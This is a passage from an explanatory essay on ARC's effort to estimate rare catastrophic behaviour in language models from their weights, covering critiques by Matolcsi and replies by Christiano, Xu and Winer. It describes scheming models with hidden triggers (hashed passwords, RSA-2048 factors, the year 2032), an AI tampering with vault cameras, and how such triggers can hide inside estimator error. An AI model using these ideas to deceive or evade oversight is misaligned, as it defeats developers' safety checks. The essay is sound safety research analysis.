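As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on larger language models. In the nearest work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead fix a prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and reweight them to match the original model. This needs considerably fewer samples than using the original directly. It could help a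 company estimate how often a known prompt will produce harmful answers over billions of queries, but it doesn't reveal dangerous prompts that nobody has thought of.

### Going beyond the last layer

One way to use more of the network is to model the activations of each layer in turn, as cumulant propagation does. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this approach and explains why ARC considers it fundamentally flawed.

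Suppose the first layer calculates h(x), a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 equally often and looks random. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But an estimator that can't analyze h treats the first result as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer, it no longer has a record of how that result was calculated, so it treats the second calculation as another independent coin flip and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

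An accurate estimate has to account for the two layers doing the same calculation, which requires modelling them together. A deep language model could repeat calculations in many layers, and errors that seem unrelated could all be in the same direction.

### Triggers that a search cannot find

Importance sampling can reweight only the inputs it finds, so if none of them produce the dangerous output, its estimate is zero, however dangerous the model is. More computing power could solve this problem in Wu and Hilton's experiment, because plain sampling had already found the rare outputs among 4.3 billion inputs. But this may not work for a model with a hidden trigger.

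A model could misbehave only when its input contains a certain password, while its weights store only the password's hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles any text into 256 bits. Checking a guess against the hash is easy, but working backwards from the hash to the password is practically impossible. Gradients don't help find the password, because an almost correct password has a completely different hash.

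ARC points out that an estimator can treat the output of a hash function as random. The chance that a given input matches the stored hash is then 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, which can be calculated without finding the password. But if the test inputs come from a list of ten million common passwords and the right one is on the list, the true probability is 10⁻⁷. To estimate this correctly, the estimator would need information about how the password was likely chosen.

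Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. A method that examines the weights might find the branch that checks the year, even if no tester could write a convincing article from 2032.

This difference also affects training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means training the model on the dangerous inputs that the search found, which is ordinary adversarial training. Lowering an estimate based on activations could in principle remove a behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger.

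### Lost in the estimator's error

David Matolcsi, whose criticisms ARC recommended to readers in 2025, considers the Wu and Hilton experiment a negative result for ARC because ARC's method did worse than the baseline. He also doubts that a better estimator would catch the best-hidden triggers. He uses Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when the AI was in training. Once someone finds the factors, the AI can check them by multiplication and conclude that it is no longer in training.

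If test prompts contained random primes of the right size, the chance that one of them was a correct factor would be roughly 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimator would report only that much extra risk. Matolcsi argues that training against this signal would probably not change the AI's plan, because the signal would be much smaller than the noise.

The same thing can happen with much larger probabilities. Suppose a harmless model sets off the catastrophe detector by accident on 10⁻¹² of test inputs. A dangerous model does the same, but also has a hidden trigger that appears in another 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs. The true probabilities of setting off the detector are then 1.000 × 10⁻¹² and 1.001 × 10⁻¹². An estimator that is often off by a factor of two could easily rate the harmless model as riskier. To distinguish the two, its relative error would have to be well below 0.1%. Plain sampling would need about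 10¹⁸ runs to reach even 0.1%.

Suppose developers train the dangerous model to lower the estimate. Removing the trigger lowers it by 0.1%. A change that keeps the trigger but makes the estimate 1% too low reduces it ten times as much, so gradient descent favors that change.

### ARC's replies

One reply is to choose test inputs that make the trigger more likely. For the 2032 model, Hilton suggests writing articles with details such as the president's name left blank, then filling the blanks at random. If there are three blanks and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a detail the model classifies as correct, the trigger appears with probability 10⁻⁹. This is 1,000 times the accidental rate of 10⁻¹², so even an estimator off by a factor of ten could distinguish the two models.

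The testers don't have to produce a convincing article. The estimator might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and infer that the model misbehaves when all three are active. But the testers still have to randomize the right details and include plausible answers among the options. Matolcsi expects this to be very hard, because every input has to look realistic and nobody has an example of the misbehaviour to work from.

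Hilton also suggests defining a distribution by a condition, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even if nobody can produce such an input. For RSA-2048, the condition could be that the prompt contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The probability of catastrophe would then be close to 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁵. Someone would still have to think of this condition, and none of the methods in Wu and Hilton's experiment could use it, because they all start by sampling inputs.

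ARC also argues that the estimates don't have to be very accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would take one more often, because it would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If an accident required 20 unrelated features to be active at once, each with probability 1%, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, so a deceptive model whose trigger had probability 10⁻¹⁵ would stand out.

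This argument depends on the catastrophe detector, which ARC acknowledges might flag some harmless actions. If it does so on 10⁻¹² of the inputs, these false alarms hide the trigger again, even if real accidents are far rarer.

ARC concedes that these measures won't catch every deceptive model, since a model might misbehave only on an input that the testers don't know about or can't produce. It hopes to handle these cases by understanding the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate also includes any information the model has about a future trigger. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for more than a year, says he still can't explain what this standard means. If it refers to a probability that the model uses in planning, he thinks the task is to extract that probability from the model, and he doesn't see how propagating distributions through the network would help.

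A reader raised a further problem in the comments on *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. A model that looks for the factors of RSA-2048 in its input might run several checks to guard against deception, and genuine factors would pass them all. An estimator that missed this common cause would underestimate the risk, and the error would grow exponentially with the number of checks. The reader thought a purely algorithmic method probably wouldn't capture enough of these connections. An ARC researcher agreed that it was "not that likely" that everything would work out as hoped, but said ARC was also open to learning some of the structure by experiment and using an algorithm only for the last step.

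Real catastrophes would also involve much more than a single token, which a simple filter could block. Matolcsi gives the example of sending ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A huge number of responses could end that way, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and tools such as a Python interpreter, which he calls "scarily ambitious".

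After the language model experiments, ARC went back to simpler networks. Cumulant propagation has since outperformed sampling on rare events in simple networks with random weights. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 said that one of the most serious objections was that small estimates get lost in the noise, though Christiano still seemed to think ARC could solve this problem.

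## Arguments about real-world data and the cost of finding explanations

Nobody has yet tested heuristic estimation on a large model trained on real-world data. ARC's experiments use inputs with an exact mathematical definition, such as Gaussian numbers or randomly drawn tokens. A chatbot is trained on text that people wrote and then answers questions from the public, and neither kind of text has such a definition. So far there are only arguments about whether the method could handle this, and the most detailed ones come from people who have worked on the problem at ARC.

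David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. ARC supported him in publishing his objections. Its researchers replied in 2025, and Christiano replied again in 2026, after the plan had changed considerably.

### Facts that a network cannot explain

The early language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man with that name became president of the United States. A full explanation would have to cover the politics and economy of 2008 and everything that led up to them. None of that is in the network, which only learned the association from text. This is an example of an empirical regularity, a fact about the outside world that a model learned from data and that its own workings cannot explain.

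ARC hoped to find an explanation for whatever a network does, so it needs an exception for facts like this one. Matolcsi's greatest fear is that nobody knows where the exception ends. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a test prompt asks it to. If researchers also treated that as an empirical regularity that needs no further explanation, the estimator would predict good behaviour from a model that is only waiting for an opportunity to take over, a mistake that sampling already leads to.

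An ARC researcher at first replied that a well-developed framework for heuristic arguments would be useful even before anyone settled this. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still preferred to work out explanations for exactly defined problems first, expecting the difficulties with real data to become more concrete afterwards.

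A reader suggested avoiding the problem by training a second network to generate realistic inputs from random numbers, then asking how often the model sets off the catastrophe detector on those inputs. The question would then be purely mathematical, because the generator, model and detector would all be fixed programs. But the generator would also have learned from real data, and its weights would contain "Barack Obama" for the same unexplained reason. Someone would still have to decide which of the generator's behaviors need explaining.

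### What to spend the search on

Under ARC's 2025 plan, a search for explanations would run alongside training, with a compute budget set as a percentage of the training compute. A loss function would score the explanation, giving more credit for explaining more important behaviour, so the search would start with whatever was important and easy to explain. This plan didn't rely on a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. ARC hoped the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

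Matolcsi objected that the search could easily use its compute on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search rewarded for finding the connection might therefore end up trying to rediscover Newton's physics. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might never reach the parts that matter for safety.

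He considered several ways to narrow the search and found problems with each. The search could cover only the model's thinking and leave out its picture of the world, but the two are probably hard to separate, and sometimes the latter matters. For example, estimating the risk of a coup may require the model's expectations about the inputs it will receive after deployment. A model's thinking probably also has features that the model can't explain, as human psychology does.

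Rewarding only explanations that the model itself "knows" would avoid the need to rediscover Newtonian physics, but it isn't clear what it means for a model to know an explanation. ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

Another option was to start from the catastrophe detector and explain only why it rarely fires. According to Matolcsi, most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there assumed that a reliable but slow detector existed. He thought this might make the budget problem easier in theory, but ARC had no way to trace the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

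Mark Xu replied that similar objections would seem to rule out gradient descent, which works. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorize every fact separately. It has to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it does better to compress "apples fall" and "pears fall" into something more general. Training divides the parameters sensibly between memorization and compression just by lowering the loss, without anyone specifying which facts to treat in which way.

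Xu hoped for a loss function over explanations that would parallel this process. An explanation would then leave a fact unexplained only to the extent that the model had memorized it during gradient descent. A deceptive model behaves well in tests because it has reasoned that this serves its goals, not because it memorized the behaviour, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning.

Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, though he found it fairly unsurprising that a method which prefers simple, accurate models learns to divide its capacity well. That preference doesn't rule out schemers, meaning models that behave well only to gain power later. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably, even when doing so made nothing simpler and had no effect on the model's performance, without spending effort on countless other details that don't affect performance either. Xu's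 analogy makes it more plausible that a suitable loss function exists, but it doesn't supply one, and ordinary training doesn't have to distinguish a sincere model from a schemer that gives the same answers.

### Explaining every computation

By 2026 ARC had changed its mind about what counts as an empirical regularity. In 2025 it expected to accept some facts without explanation, such as Christiano's example of the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But the queen's value follows from the rules of chess, even if it is hard to derive, and an estimator that could assume it without explanation might also assume that the model tells the truth.

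ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept learned facts only about data from an unknown source. A chess game between two programs contains no such data. The estimator should therefore be able to calculate from the rules and the programs' weights that losing its queen makes one program, say, 96.2% less likely to beat the other. ARC wants this prediction to be more accurate than an estimate made by playing out many games.

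Chess also contains more detail than any explanation could list. In many positions, the only reason a move wins may be a long calculation that applies to that position alone. ARC handles such detail with computation. It uses a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to be estimated, π is the advice and m is the amount of computation allowed. The advice describes the structure that the network learned, and a larger m lets the estimator work through more of the unstructured detail. In ARC's circuit with 90 irrelevant input bits, for example, the advice identifies those bits and the estimator uses its computing time to work through the remaining cases.

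This removes the budget problem for computations. The advice has to describe the whole network, so nobody needs a loss function that ranks behaviours by importance. The requirement also resolves the worry about apples and the Moon, because a theory of gravity that the network never learned isn't part of the network's structure.

ARC still needs to decide which facts about the data to accept. Christiano argues that preferring simpler facts is enough and that no sharp cutoff is needed. A tiny part of a model's weights can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But stating that a model M behaves well on every input in the data requires describing M, so the statement is about as complicated as M. No reasonable learning method would adopt the hypothesis that the data come from a process that draws inputs at random and discards any on which M misbehaves, though this is possible in theory.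 The estimator would have to derive M's good behaviour from simpler facts and M's weights.

This argument requires that the facts about the data not refer to M. The estimator already has M's weights, so if the facts could mention M, "M behaves well on these inputs" would be a very short statement. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as separating what one learns about the data from the mechanistic analysis of models that use it, but nobody has yet built a system that does this.

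A smaller version of the budget problem remains, because someone has to choose which facts about the data the estimator should learn. Christiano answers that gradient descent teaches a model things that lower its loss, so an estimator that learns enough about the data to predict that loss should capture at least what the model could have learned. This works best for facts that noticeably affect the loss. A fact that matters in one document out of ten million barely changes the average loss, but a hidden trigger could depend on it, so the prediction would have to be extremely precise to capture it.

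The revision makes the rest of the plan harder. ARC must now account for all the structure a network learned, most of which has nothing to do with safety. It can also no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. Christiano accepts that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but he sees an advantage in moving the difficulty to the early steps, because ARC would find out sooner if it was going to fail.

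Working up to large language models gradually won't be easy either. When a reader proposed chess programs as an intermediate step, Christiano replied that they avoid some of the trouble with unknown inputs, but that explaining one would probably be just as hard as explaining a language model. Predicting the winner of a game also requires explaining both players.

The revised plan also depends more on the belief that every surprising computational fact has a reason. Matolcsi finds the Hadamard conjecture the most worrying possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one. ARC was therefore committed to the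 view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

In reply to Christiano's update, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail, so his objections still concern the 2025 plan.

### Tools, the internet and other agents

An AI system's success can depend on things outside its weights, such as a Python interpreter, web search or help from people. An explanation drawn from the weights can't include everything on the internet, so ARC concluded that it should contain as much about the outside world as the model has learned. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's other aims. ARC wants to explain why the model actually succeeds, but an explanation limited to the model's beliefs seems to explain only why the model expects to succeed.

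Suppose a model relies on a calculator that gives wrong answers to 5% of questions, and the model treats every answer as correct. An explanation based on the model's beliefs would overestimate its success rate.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the explanation should include facts about the environment, such as how accurate the calculator is, and that the estimator should learn these facts from observation. It would represent them as flexibly as an ordinary machine learning model does and judge them by how well they predict. The estimator would learn the calculator's 5% error rate by observing it, and could then work out from the weights how those errors affect the model's answers. This resolves the confusion about whose beliefs matter, but it requires observations of every tool that affects the model's answers.

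People and other AI systems are harder to explain than calculators. Matolcsi expects to find food in his local shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, even though he has no idea where they buy the food. He calls this a teleological explanation, one that relies on somebody's goals, and he doubts that anyone could give a short account of a world full of people without such explanations.

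But such explanations can hide what ARC wants to find. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond in a vault, with cameras to show whether the diamond is still there. One could predict that the cameras will show the diamond because the AI is competent and has that goal. This explanation would fit both an AI that protects the diamond and one that steals it and tampers with the cameras. The same difficulty arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Matolcsi couldn't find out how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

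Christiano agrees that if an AI builds another AI, neither we nor the first AI will be certain that the new one is aligned. ARC hopes only to give AIs that do research the same techniques it gives human researchers, and doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. This more limited aim still leaves the problem of hired helpers. The new plan requires the estimator to explain the guard's behaviour from its weights, so "because it wants to" is no longer an adequate explanation of what the guard does. But the helpers are still part of the environment, which the estimator models only from past observations, and they may never have had a reason to tamper with a camera before.

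Readers of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the approach would extend to AI systems that keep learning after deployment, and to groups of agents that interact over long periods. An explanation of a system's weights would go out of date as the system learned. When agents interact, each agent's inputs depend on what the others do, so estimating one agent's behaviour could require explaining all of them.

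Timing is another difficulty. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and only later train it for particular tasks. ARC wants to build the explanation during training, so it has to start before anyone knows which behaviour will matter. In 2025 it proposed explaining why the model predicts text well, in a way general enough to adapt quickly to any later question. The model can adapt like this, so perhaps an explanation can too. Matolcsi found the prospect daunting. He also noted that a developer might keep using an old base model whose training ARC had no chance to follow, and ARC might then have to ask for a new one trained from scratch.

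### Sampling nature but not the model

Analyzing a chatbot's weights cannot reveal how often people will ask it for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count such requests in real conversations. Using those counts to predict future requests seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer resolves the conflict by applying the rule only to the model. Gradient descent has heavily optimized the weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimized nature this way. It is therefore safe to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model remains mechanistic.

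Winer's simplest example is a function f whose input x is Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. To estimate the average of f from T samples of x, one could run f on each sample and average the results. Or one could use the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculate the average of f over the Gaussian with that mean. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with both methods, but it is smaller with the second.

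The difference can be large for rare events. Suppose x has variance 1 and a true mean of 0, and f outputs 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is 0.00135. Running f on 1,000 samples and averaging the outputs gives a typical error of about 0.0012, nearly as large as the true average. The mean of x estimated from the same samples is typically off by about 0.03, which changes the calculated probability by only 0.00014, about 10%. Running f would need about 69 times as many samples to be as accurate.

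This advantage depends on x being Gaussian. Suppose that one input in a hundred instead comes from a Gaussian that is three times as wide. The true probability of exceeding 3 is then 0.0029, but the calculated one stays close to 0.00135 however many samples we collect. For a threshold of 6, the true probability is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 200,000 times the calculated one of about 10⁻⁹. Running f on 100,000 samples would reveal the problem, because about 23 would be above 6.

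A richer description of the inputs could include the wider Gaussian. Winer suggests, for instance, treating real data as the output of a generative model with unknown parameters. But this description must be accurate for rare inputs, which appear least often in the samples.

In Matolcsi's example, a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. If a prompt with one of the properties has a 10% chance of having a second, and a prompt with two has a 10% chance of having the third, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts could easily contain no prompt with two of the properties.

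The connection between the properties is a fact about people, so studying the model may not reveal it. In 2025 ARC held that the estimator needs to find the connection only if the model's weights represent it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable as a defence against a scheming model, which can plan only around what it has learned. But a model's weights usually contain no information about how often it will misbehave by accident, so he doesn't expect the estimates to help much in predicting ordinary failures.

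Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the data. Other inputs may not be neutral either. Deployed models read messages from other AI systems that were also optimized by gradient descent, and an AI agent's own actions influence what it sees next. ARC would need a way to tell which inputs it can treat as neutral. ARC has spent very little time on real data so far, though Winer says the subject has gone from a problem nobody there knew how to approach to a series of definite technical questions.

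### Telling good reasons from bad ones

The diamond in the vault is an example from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, applies anomaly detection to this example. In training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If they later show it because someone has tampered with them, a mechanistic anomaly detector should flag this because the usual explanation no longer applies.

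There is still no precise conjecture behind this idea. Winer wrote in 2026 that he couldn't begin to describe how such a detector would work, and didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC is concentrating for now on why models get a low loss.

Matolcsi expects too many false alarms. He imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, a kind of attack that never appeared in training. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robots down. The diamond is safe and the cameras are accurate, but none of this happened in the usual way, so a detector that can catch camera tampering would probably flag it too. His colleagues agreed about far-fetched cases like this, but Matolcsi suspected that even a new type of drill might set off the alarm. If one harmless situation in a thousand did so and real tampering happened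 once in a million, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

A looser definition of "the usual way" would produce fewer false alarms but might miss a betrayal. A scheming model that turns on its developers arguably does so for the same reason it behaved well before, which is that the action helps it gain power. Xu's earlier answer, that the model's check on the date would give a new result, avoids this problem only if the detector is sensitive to small changes, which brings back the false alarms.

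ARC suggested distinguishing tampering from unusual but honest behaviour by predicting what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only half of its planned actions. An honest AI that did only half its job of guarding the diamond might lose it, but all the cameras would show that it was gone. If an AI tampered with only half of the cameras, their pictures would contradict each other. So if carrying out half of a plan would produce contradictory pictures, the plan probably involves tampering.

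Matolcsi liked the idea but found cases where it fails. An AI could hire someone to tamper with all the cameras, and carrying out half of that plan might produce no tampering. An honest AI could also look guilty if a robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends only half of them, because the robber's tampering will make the pictures contradict each other. ARC had no solution to that problem in 2025.

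ARC also studied an easier version in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. A trusted model T gives good answers but is slow, and a faster model U learns to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from T's, and the goal is to detect it without running T. Matolcsi doubts that this helps. In chess, T could be a search through every possible continuation, and U a neural network that picks a move almost instantly. They might often choose the same move, but he can't imagine explaining why by matching parts of one to parts of the other.

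Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that simpler detectors identified anomalies well on some tasks, but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the techniques might be good enough when little is at stake. Nobody can yet produce the kind of explanation ARC wants for a language model, so these results don't show how well a detector based on one would work.

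Christiano thinks that ordinary estimates could do much of the same job. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he suggests asking an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimator would never report that a model "is trying to take over", but its answer should rise sharply once a takeover attempt began. This fails if the AI can hide the evidence from any investigation. One could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks that answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants. In the remaining cases, the estimator would have to refer to the diamond itself and not only to what people observe, and he has only a partial account of how to do that.

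### The researchers' odds

Christiano says ARC's plan rests on two assumptions. He is confident that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is feasible. Mathematicians have generally managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but gradient descent finds far more complicated ones. Christiano told a reader that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

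*Returning to ARC* gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't. Christiano still considers the project worthwhile. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its conjectures are now specific enough to test.

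Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and reported that his colleagues usually gave 10–20%. He acknowledged that his estimate might sound overconfident. He explained that with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working at ARC, so the figure partly reflects his decision to leave. Both estimates predate ARC's results on wide random networks and its revised plan for empirical regularities. Matolcsi said he would change his mind if a single method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, but ARC hasn't yet produced such a method. He did think there was a decent chance that the research would yield a useful practical technique along the way.

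Christiano leads ARC and Matolcsi quit it, so neither is neutral. But their views on how hard the problem is are closer than their numbers are, since Christiano also expects the ambitious version to fail.

His 10% estimate covers only success before broadly superhuman AI, which may arrive soon. In November 2026 he told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He doesn't appear to have published new odds for ARC since then.

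## How an estimate for a large model could be checked

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is most useful when nobody can measure that chance directly. If an estimator puts a model's chance of catastrophe at 10⁻¹² per prompt, seeing one catastrophe would take about a trillion prompts, or nearly three years for a service that answers a billion a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are now used so heavily that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur after release. A developer might therefore eventually get a measurement, but only after a catastrophe had happened.

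Sampling can still rule out some estimates. If the true rate were 3 × 10⁻⁹, a billion prompts would produce at least one catastrophe 95% of the time, so a billion prompts without one would refute an estimate of 10⁻⁶. A single catastrophe in a billion prompts would count heavily against an estimate of 10⁻¹², because the chance of seeing one at that rate is only 1 in 1,000. But if the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰, a billion prompts will probably produce no catastrophes, and the developer won't learn that an estimate of 10⁻¹² was a hundred times too low.

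People can also check an estimator indirectly, by testing it on questions with measurable answers and then deciding whether to trust it on the rest. ARC doesn't let its estimators use this kind of inference about a network, but the inference is easier to defend for an estimator, because people can read the estimator's code and nobody has trained it to look good on the test. The checks with the most reliable measurements tend to be the least directly related to the question about catastrophe.

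| Check | What researchers have done | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Common behaviour | Compared estimates with sampling on random networks and tiny trained ones | Doing so for a large language model |
| Rare events of known frequency | Tested estimates on language models with up to four layers | Testing weight-based estimates on planted behaviour |
| Forecasts from samples | Forecast rare behaviour of large language models | Comparing the forecasts with weight-based estimates |
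| Circuits | Tested whether a circuit reproduces a language model's behaviour | Giving the circuit to an estimator as advice |
| Changed inputs | Measured how much rewording a prompt matters | Predicting the effect from the weights |

### Success rates on mathematics problems

Christiano's 2026 example of an unexplained computation is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone with access can measure the model's success rate by running it and counting correct answers, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

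A test of such a prediction could have three steps:

1. Testers write a program that generates problems and checks answers. They choose 100 settings, such as longer numbers or more steps, so that the model's success rates vary widely.
2. The estimator receives the weights, the program and any advice, with as much compute as 100 runs of the model per setting. It commits to its 100 estimates before anyone runs the model on the problems.
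3. Testers run the model 10,000 times per setting. They compare the estimator's mean squared error with the error from using only 100 runs.

At a success rate of 90%, 100 runs give a typical error of 3 percentage points and 10,000 runs give 0.3, so the reference is accurate enough to show which method was more accurate. The test needs a range of settings because an estimator that always answered "90%" could score well on problems of similar difficulty. Testers should also report the compute used to produce the advice, which ARC allows to be as much as training used.

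An estimator could still be accurate on one model by luck. The Alignment Research Center prefers to average the error over separately trained networks, which makes this less likely. Few developers would retrain a large model just for this check, but they could average over versions saved during training instead.

If an estimator did only as well as sampling, that would be weak evidence, because an estimator that relied on hidden sampling would do as well too. It would be more persuasive if the estimator clearly beat sampling. Otherwise, testers would have to read the code to check for hidden sampling, which might be hard to spot. In the Alignment Research Center's overview, Winer also rules out building a very complicated object from the model, trying it on 100 samples and assuming that their average holds in general.

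Even this test is hard if the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, because the estimator has to account for thousands of steps, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it. An easier first version would have the model answer in a single token, with no reasoning first.

An accurate estimate for a large model would be a breakthrough, since ARC can't yet produce one for a trained network with 432 parameters. But we wouldn't learn much from it about the risk of catastrophe, because an estimated success rate could be right to within a tenth of a percentage point even if the estimator had missed a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion.

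### Rare events with a known frequency

Wu and Hilton got their reference values by running each small language model 4.3 billion times. Running a large model that many times would take a great deal of compute. Researchers could instead plant a harmless behaviour in it and control how often the trigger appears.

Suppose researchers train a model to write a certain nonsense word when a prompt contains four cues, and each cue appears independently in one test prompt in 1,000. All four then appear together with probability 10⁻¹². The researchers can put all four cues into prompts on purpose to confirm that the model nearly always writes the word.

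The true rate might still differ from 10⁻¹². Prompts with exactly three cues are about 4,000 times as common as prompts with all four. If 1% of them set off the behaviour, they add 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the overall rate, 40 times the intended rate. The researchers would have to measure each combination of cues separately and weight the results by how common each combination is. For prompts with no cues, which make up 99.6% of the total, even a billion runs without the behaviour would only show that the rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁹. So anyone who claims to know that the overall rate is 10⁻¹² is assuming that the model almost never writes the word without a cue.

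The people running the estimator shouldn't know which models contain a planted behaviour, and some models should have no planted behaviour. ARC's method would need to follow the training that plants the behaviour, so passing this test would support using the method only on models for which someone keeps records of the training.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a planted test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, but it tested forecasts from samples rather than estimates from weights. They told a language model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with prompts. About 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective because an algorithm had optimized them. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The same design would work for a weight-based estimator, but the planted prompts would have to be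 far rarer to resemble a hidden trigger.

For a fixed prompt, a weight-based estimate could be checked against the steering method of Angell and colleagues, which is a more efficient reference than ordinary sampling and a harder baseline to beat. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. This comparison excluded prompts for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer. The method also gave one estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², but nobody has confirmed an estimate that small by ordinary sampling. It would be interesting if a weight-based estimate agreed with it, but both could be wrong.

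Testers also need to choose their scoring rule in advance, because the choice can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu warn that giving extra weight to the rarest events also gives extra weight to the noise in those events' reference values.

A good result on planted behaviour would show that an estimator can get very small probabilities roughly right in a large trained model, but not that it can find behaviour nobody planted. Researchers would probably plant something compact, with a few recognizable cues, whereas a disposition that developed over months of training could be spread across the whole network.

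### Forecasts from samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. A model that chooses its words at random may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it nearly always refuses. The paper calls the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability, p. This probability is informative even when none of the sampled answers is harmful.

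The method converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecaster fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest p is about 5 in a million and the highest is about 6 in 10,000. Their scores are −2.5 and −2.0. If the score keeps rising by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest p among 10,000 prompts should be about 1%, a score of −1.5. The highest among 100,000 should be about 7%, a score of −1.0.

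The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on four Claude models with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. Some misses were very large, so the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

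Schwarzer and Niekum later got less encouraging results when they applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

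The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the sample. It also assumes that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If the score jumps only when a rare cue appears, a line fitted to prompts without the cue can't predict the jump.

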